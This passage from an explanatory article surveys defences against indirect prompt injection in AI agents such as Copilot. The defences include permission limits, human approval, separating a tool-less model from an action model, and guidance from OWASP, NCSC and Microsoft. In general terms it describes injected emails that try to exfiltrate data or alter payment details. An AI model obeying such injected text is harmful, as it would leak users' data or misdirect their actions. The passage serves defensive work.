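The most direct way to limit what an injected email can extract is to restrict permissions. A company can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them, so the email can't obtain their contents through a summary, but then Copilot can't summarise them for employees either. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also introduced options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, with a similar loss of useful information. Blocking known routes for leaking data, such as images loaded from an outsider's server,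 usually restricts users less.

Another option is to require users to confirm risky actions. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user must approve and send it. This interrupts the user and prevents full automation, and someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day may stop checking them. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 41 defences they reviewed rely on people in some way, and they describe how much intervention users will accept as an open question.

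A more thorough approach separates untrusted data from control. One model, which has no tools, processes the outside text. A second model chooses the actions but never receives that text. In the strictest version, the second model can pass the first model's summary to the user without processing it. This works for summarising email but not for tasks such as fixing a reported bug, where the right action depends on what the report contains.

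Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues relax the separation by letting the first model send numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. For the lunch email, it could send the hour and a room from a list, and neither can contain an instruction about penguins. In their shopping agent, the first model gives each product review two scores, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. Attack success fell to zero in all three of their case studies, which covered shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs.

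The guarantee covers injected instructions but not false information. A dishonest review can still receive a high score and influence the purchase, and Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues exclude this from their definition of an attack. The restriction also discards detail that may matter. For example, a bug-fixing agent receives only a file name, a line number and a type of bug instead of the whole report.

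Strict controls can make an agent much less useful. Wang and colleagues conclude that 34 of the 41 defences can't support tasks in which the user has authorised the agent to act on what it finds. In their tests with GPT-4o-mini, Progent, a system that enforces rules about tool use, almost eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. But the agent's usefulness fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even without an attack. Progent also did little against payloads that changed a detail of a permitted action, such as the account number for a payment.

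### Official advice

The main public guidance treats filtering as one layer among several. OWASP's entry on prompt injection recommends filtering inputs and outputs, giving the application as little access as possible, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, marking outside content as untrusted, and testing the system with simulated attacks.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts more emphasis on system design. In its post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C advises developers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He also recommends monitoring for signs of attack, including failed tool calls. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be unsuitable. Microsoft similarly advises organisations to assume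 that indirect injections will happen and to design systems that limit the damage.

For the assistant that summarises the lunch email, this advice could mean blocking it from sending messages or opening other files while it processes mail from outsiders. An injection that got past the filter could still make the assistant add a remark about penguins to the summary, but couldn't make it send the guest list to anyone.
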